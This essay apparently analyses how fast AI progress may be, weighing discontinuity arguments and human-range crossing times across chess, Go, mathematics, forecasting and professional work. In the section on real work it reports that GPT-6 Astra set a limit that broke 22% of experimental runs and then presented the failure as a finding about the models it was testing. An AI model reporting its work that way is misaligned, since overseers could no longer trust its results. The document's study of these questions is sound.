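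Yudkowsky replies that progress may come as a shock even if it looks smooth in hindsight, once somebody has found the right measure to plot. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. A minor journal publishes a paper about it the year it goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society the year it goes from 66 to 200. World output might give no warning either, because regulators could keep early AI systems out of much of the economy. Yudkowsky has suggested that AI could wipe out humanity while self-driving cars are still waiting for approval.

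The website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a related objection. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?* argues that extending a straight line for a year or two often works, but nobody knows which height on the line corresponds to which ability. For instance, one can forecast how well a model will predict text without knowing how well it will play chess.

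This seriously limits what AI Impacts' method can show, but it doesn't refute the finding that large jumps are rare. The AI whose IQ triples every year has no discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Yudkowsky also expects jumps in the underlying technology, and on that question the two sides argue mostly by analogy. Yudkowsky cites bombs and the first aeroplane, while Christiano cites ships, computers and the Industrial Revolution. Christiano's case is strongest when many well-funded groups compete to improve the same thing, which describes AI much better now than it did in 2018.

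### Has AI jumped already?

AI Impacts said that a substantial jump in recent AI progress would raise its estimate, and researchers can now check several candidates. An early candidate is AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped turn the field towards deep learning. The contest counted an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among a system's five guesses. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to 16.4%. At the earlier rate of 2.4 points a year, that drop would have taken almost four years, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of a trend based on only two years of results. AI Impacts concluded that AlexNet was not a ten-year discontinuity, but on a linear trend no system could have been one, because the threshold was a drop of 26.4 points and even a perfect score would have been a drop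 of only 25.8.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6, while the best earlier model, released in June, had scored 130.0. The record had been rising by about 3 points a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023, which would put o1-mini about two years ahead of trend. The lead is closer to one year if one uses Epoch AI's figure for non-reasoning models, 6 points a year. After o1-mini, the record rose by about 14 points a year. AI Impacts had noticed a similar pattern in other technologies, in which a jump comes with a lasting change of pace.

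In *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record of 169. At 14 points a year, that gain is worth a little over four months of progress, before subtracting the time since the earlier record. Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June, so the record rose by ten months' worth of progress in five months, putting it about five months ahead of that rate. Some of this may be noise, since Epoch AI gives a range of 159 to 166 for Fable 5's score alone.

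Progress can look much more abrupt at a single company than across the industry. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, solved under 10% of the hardest problems on FrontierMath, a mathematics test. Fable 5 solved 88% in June. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already reached about 75%, so the industry's best result rose far less than Anthropic's own.

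The clearest recent jump is in hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at breaking into software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examined the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. Seven months is far below AI Impacts' threshold of ten years.

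### When ten years is too long

A technology that improves slowly can meet the ten-year threshold with a small gain. Chemical explosives doubled in power about once every five hundred years, so a ten-year jump in that trend would have been a gain of about 1.4%, far less than AI improves in a year.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon". This is the length of a task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons on mostly software-related tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. A year contains 3.3 such doublings:

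2^(12 / 3.6) ≈ 10

A model one year ahead of this trend could do tasks ten times as long. Public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026, so a one-year jump would take them to about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A developer with such a model might have an enormous advantage, but AI Impacts would not count the jump as even a moderate discontinuity. A ten-year jump would multiply the time horizon by about ten billion, to tasks that would take a person well over a hundred million years of full-time work. The absence of ten-year jumps in AI is therefore weak evidence that there will be no dangerous surprises.

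Years are still useful for measuring lost warning, because an ability that arrives seven months early leaves people seven months less to prepare, whatever the ability is. But at METR's rate, seven months also amounts to nearly a fourfold gain, and hacking may improve faster or slower than that. Someone worried about a decisive lead needs to know the size of the gain as well as the time.

Fast progress can create a large gap between developers without any jump. If every developer followed METR's trend exactly, a developer six months behind the leader would have a time horizon less than a third as long. AI Impacts had suggested that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large discontinuity. That is less convincing when an ordinary delay of a few months leaves a rival so far behind.

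### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Time horizons have been growing faster. In early 2025 METR had estimated that they doubled about every seven months. An intelligence explosion would begin with this kind of acceleration, but a surge in spending would also cause it, so it matters how much of the research AI is doing.

According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026), Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

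A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, gave a different impression in an interview. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The October statement is better evidence because it came with measurements, though the interview may reflect newer models.

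Both could also be true. If AI research is getting harder (that is, if recalcitrance is rising), AI's help might be keeping progress steady. AI's contribution would then be growing even though the growth rate stayed flat. To find out, a laboratory would have to estimate how fast it would have progressed without that help, for example by giving comparable research teams different amounts of access to AI.

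## How wide is the human range, and how long does AI take to cross it?

If human abilities fill only a narrow band, AI could go quickly from well below human ability to well above it without any jump. The human range is the span of performance on a task, from a human beginner to the best human. The crossing time is the number of years AI took to get from the bottom of this range to the top.

Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* argues that the human range of intelligence is narrow. In everyday life, intelligence seems to run from the "village idiot" to Einstein. Yudkowsky drew a much longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end, the last two almost side by side. Both people have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so their brains are much closer in design to each other than to a chimpanzee's. The cognitive scientist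 Douglas Hofstadter saw the diagram at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far to the right.

The line has no dates on it, so using it to make a forecast requires assuming that levels close together in design are also close together in development time. Scott Alexander spells this out in his Slate Star Codex post *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. In his example, if AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030, it might match an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

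### Similar brains, different performance

Measured performance varies a great deal between people, even among those good enough to work in a laboratory or enter a mathematics competition. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. AI Impacts acknowledges that training and non-cognitive skills may account for some of the gap.

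Yudkowsky could accept all this, since his claim was about the design of brains. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, therefore challenged the inference from similar designs to easy improvement. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. Someone building a car from scratch might conclude that once it reaches two miles an hour, it will soon match the fastest cars in the yard. But the slow cars are slow because something in them is broken, such as a fuel tank. An afternoon's tinkering would fix one, because nearly all the design work for a fast car has already been done. The home-made car has none of that work behind it and might need two centuries of engineering.

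Human brains may differ for the same reason. Every generation brings new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. How much people vary would then depend on how often such mutations arise, how much damage they do and how strongly selection favours intelligence, not on how hard it would be for an engineer to improve the design. Grace's extreme example is the brain of a dead person, which closely resembles a living one. AI outperformed dead brains long ago, but that didn't indicate that it would soon outperform living ones.

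A commenter objected that a dead brain lacks the most important thing, its electrical activity. Grace agreed, and said her point was that similar structure is not enough. The commenter also asked whether computers might quickly become better copies of a design they already had. She thought this unlikely, because the best AI at any time is the best anyone knows how to build, and with so many people working on it, a good design would not be left with easily fixed flaws. I would be less sure of this for current AI if small changes in training or use can bring out abilities that a model already has.

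The mutation argument also limits what AI Impacts can claim. If people would vary widely in intelligence no matter how hard it is to improve, then wide variation is not evidence that AI progress will be slow. AI Impacts accepts this, and says that without knowing where the differences come from, "we cannot conclude much at all" about the pace of AI progress.

### Alexander's explanations

Alexander found Yudkowsky's argument very convincing until he saw AI Impacts' finding that AI usually takes decades to get from mediocre to brilliant. He thought mutations explained why people vary, but not why the gap between a mouse and an average person seems so much larger than the gap between that person and Einstein. He tried three other explanations.

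One explanation Alexander considers for the wide human range is that the brain is badly suited to tasks like chess. A child whose powerful computer runs only the game Minecraft could build a calculator out of Minecraft blocks, but it would manage only a few operations a second. Bad chess players might be using their brains in a similarly roundabout way, while masters use more of the brain's underlying computing power. Alexander objects that driving uses abilities that evolution did build in, yet in 2017 self-driving cars seemed to have stalled between the worst human drivers and the best.

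Another possible explanation is that AI is superhuman at some parts of a task and poor at others, and the average lands within the human range. Alexander was surprised that it lands there so often. A reader replied that people only hold contests between humans and computers when both have a chance, so nobody holds one for compiling spreadsheets. This selection is a problem for crossing times in general, because AI Impacts' list leaves out tasks that computers mastered at once, such as arithmetic.

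Alexander thought the best-fitting explanation was that humans are so far beyond other animals that even the variation among humans is large. On an invented scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. Most of the distance from mouse to Einstein would then lie inside the human range. But the answer depends on the scale. Encephalization quotient, a measure of brain size adjusted for body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from chimpanzee to human is larger than the step from mouse to chimpanzee if measured by subtraction (5 against 2), but smaller if measured by ratio (3 times against 5 times).

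Alexander also saw bad news in a wide human range. If evolution crossed such a wide range so quickly, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge.

### How long past crossings took

Crossing times avoid the problem of choosing a scale for minds, because they only require dates. AI Impacts collected these:

| Task | Bottom of the range | Top of the range | Years |
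|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | Beginner, 1987 or earlier | Best human, 2017 | over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner, about 1956 | Level with the world champion, 1994 | about 38 |
| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 21 |
| ImageNet image recognition | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |
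| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert, 1996 | Expert, late 2016 | about 10 as stated, 20 by these dates |

Chess has the best data. Players gain Elo points by winning and lose them by losing, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, so a player 200 points ahead should take about 76% of the points. A beginner has a rating of around 800. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a program at that level in 1957. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, above the 2851 of Garry Kasparov, then the highest human rating, and by July 2020 the best program had 3558. The average yearly gains before and after machines passed the best human were

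(2902 − 800) / 49 ≈ 43 points

(3558 − 2902) / 14 ≈ 47 points

At 43 points a year, each year's best program would score about 56% against the previous year's. The rate hardly changed at the top of the human range, so there is no sign that what Bostrom calls recalcitrance rose or fell sharply there relative to the effort going in.

The 1957 rating comes from a diagram in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, which gives no source for it, and another unsourced graph shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950. But if the 1957 program's correct rating was 400 or 1200, the first rate would be 51 or 35 points a year, which is not far from 47. A harder problem is that Elo measures strength only against the other players in the pool, and the strongest programs now play mostly each other.

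In Go, by contrast, progress sped up sharply near the top of the human range. Programs improved gradually for decades, and in 1997 the best one beat an eleven-year-old only with a head start of eleven stones. According to Slate Star Codex, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game by September 2015. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the top of the range to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, and a later version won 89 of 100 games against the version that beat him. The whole crossing took more than thirty years, but AI went from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating one of the best in about six months, so the average speed over the whole range can greatly understate the speed near the top.

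The other entries are rougher. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* infers beginner-level play partly from a rise in IBM's share price around the time the company showed its program to shareholders. At the top of the range, the program Chinook never beat the champion Marion Tinsley, who withdrew with pancreatic cancer after they had drawn six games. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) relies on private conversations with programmers for its starting date in this strategy video game, and its end point is a win against a strong professional, not the best player.

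The short ImageNet time partly reflects a narrower range. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) used five untrained people, made up of the researchers and some friends, who got between 74% and 89% of the images right, with a median of 81%. Its trained human was the better of two people who had studied the categories, and had an error rate of 5.1%. Few people practise this task, so nobody knows what the ImageNet equivalent of a chess champion would score.

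The entry on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from images, covers even less of the human range and doesn't measure how long AI took to get from beginner to expert. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye specialists, who on average caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. A 1996 program caught 88% of cases but cleared only 84% of healthy eyes, so it was already better than specialists at detecting the disease.

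### What sets the pace

How long AI takes to cross the human range depends on how wide the range is and how fast AI improves, and neither is fixed. Early chess programs mostly searched through possible moves, and each further move ahead multiplies the number of positions to check. A commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that exponential growth in computing power therefore produced only a steady increase in how far ahead a program could look. Faster growth in computing power or a better algorithm would have shortened the crossing without changing the human range.

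The range also shrinks if it leaves out people who have never practised. One respondent to the Go figure argues that AI took decades to get from the level of people who barely play to the level of people who have trained for most of their lives. If everybody trained hard, the gap between an unusually weak player and the best might be only about ten stones, the unit of Go handicaps. The respondent guesses that, around the strength of AlphaZero, doubling the size of the model is worth about one stone. Closing a ten-stone gap would then take ten doublings, or a model about 1,000 times larger. That would take twenty years if models doubled in size every two years, but three if they grew tenfold every year.

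The reply also suggests that a sudden surge in research spending could take a system from average to best human performance within a year, but that AGI developers will probably already be spending too much for another surge of that size.

### Mathematics and forecasting

Recent crossings can be compared by timing each one from the first result on a test, with human specialists clearly ahead, to the first result where they have lost that clear lead and do not regain it in later results. These times cover only the upper part of the human range, so they are not comparable with the times for whole crossings in the table.

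FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems, written mostly by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each writer spent weeks on a short piece of research and turned the result into a question with a checkable answer. The specialists' score is in effect 100%, since they had solved their own problems. The best AI scored about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). Epoch AI, which runs the test, had suggested that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, so the crossing took fourteen months.

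Epoch AI changed the test along the way, correcting twelve of the original fifty problems and removing seven. This cannot explain much of the rise, because even if all nineteen had been impossible to get right at first, a perfect score would have been 62%, and the best AI scored far below that.

AI has also solved problems that no human had. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* mentions two examples. An OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry in May 2026, and in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra with Claude Fable 5. In October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems out of about 4,000 it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions, which is roughly 6% of the problems attempted.

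Success rates vary widely with the choice of problem. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave AI systems ten problems with known solutions of at most twelve pages. The best system solved nine within 24 hours without human help. Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 of the more interesting and difficult open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and allowed $300 of computing per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and four other models solved none. Human mathematicians had solved none of the 68, so there is no human score for comparison.

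The forecasting site Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means that the professionals did better. According to Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the bots scored −11.3 in the third quarter of 2024, −8.9 in the fourth quarter, −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026, and −0.26 in summer 2026. The professionals' lead was statistically clear in all of these 2024 and 2025 contests except the one in the fourth quarter of 2024. It was not clear in either 2026 contest, so the crossing took about a year and a half. All of the visible progress came after the second quarter of 2025.

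The individual results are less favorable to AI. In spring, Metaculus found that nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four still did. It is also unclear how much of the human range this covers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains that forecasting has no absolute scale, so one can only compare groups of forecasters with each other.

A second test supports the same conclusion. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It says AI has not equalled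 superforecasters in its work for clients, though it admits that the sample is small.

These crossings are quick, but AI had sometimes crossed the top of the human range quickly before. It took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the best human at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and less time in Go. Chess took much longer. Professional play starts at a rating of about 2200, so at 43 points a year programs would have needed about sixteen years to get from 2200 to 2902.

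### Real work

AI has not finished crossing the human range on ordinary professional work. Epoch AI gave models some of its own tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met those standards. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-ranked on Epoch AI's index of capabilities.

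Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the leaders in an earlier round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They count this as a failure because someone has to find and fix the mistakes. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented this as a finding about the models it was testing. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on open-ended ones. That may be why AI learned so quickly to solve mathematics problems with checkable answers. The test is biased against AI, though, because Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task once Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try.

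Freelance work shows a similar gap, though it is closing. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI does a paid project at least as well as a professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts the highest rate so far at 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, up from 2.5% when the index began.

### Yudkowsky's later view

In 2025 Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance between the village idiot and Einstein, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that the crossing so far had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. When a reader pointed out that the original essay was about the space of possible minds, not speed, Yudkowsky confirmed that he had been wrong about the time.

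If AI reached the village idiot's level in 2024, it took about two years to start solving open problems in mathematics. That is much longer than Alexander's single day but far less than the 49 years it took in chess. The starting point is debatable, though, because language models could answer far more factual questions than most people well before they could reason reliably.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers think the crossing was slow because of how language models learn. Training on internet text quickly brings a model to roughly ordinary human ability, but much less text shows it how to think like a genius, so further progress needs new research. Others reply that measured abilities have kept rising smoothly, with no slowdown at the point where imitation should have stopped being enough. A system that doesn't imitate people need not slow down there. For example, the October 2017 version of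 AlphaGo learned only by playing against itself, and it passed through the whole human range in a single training run.
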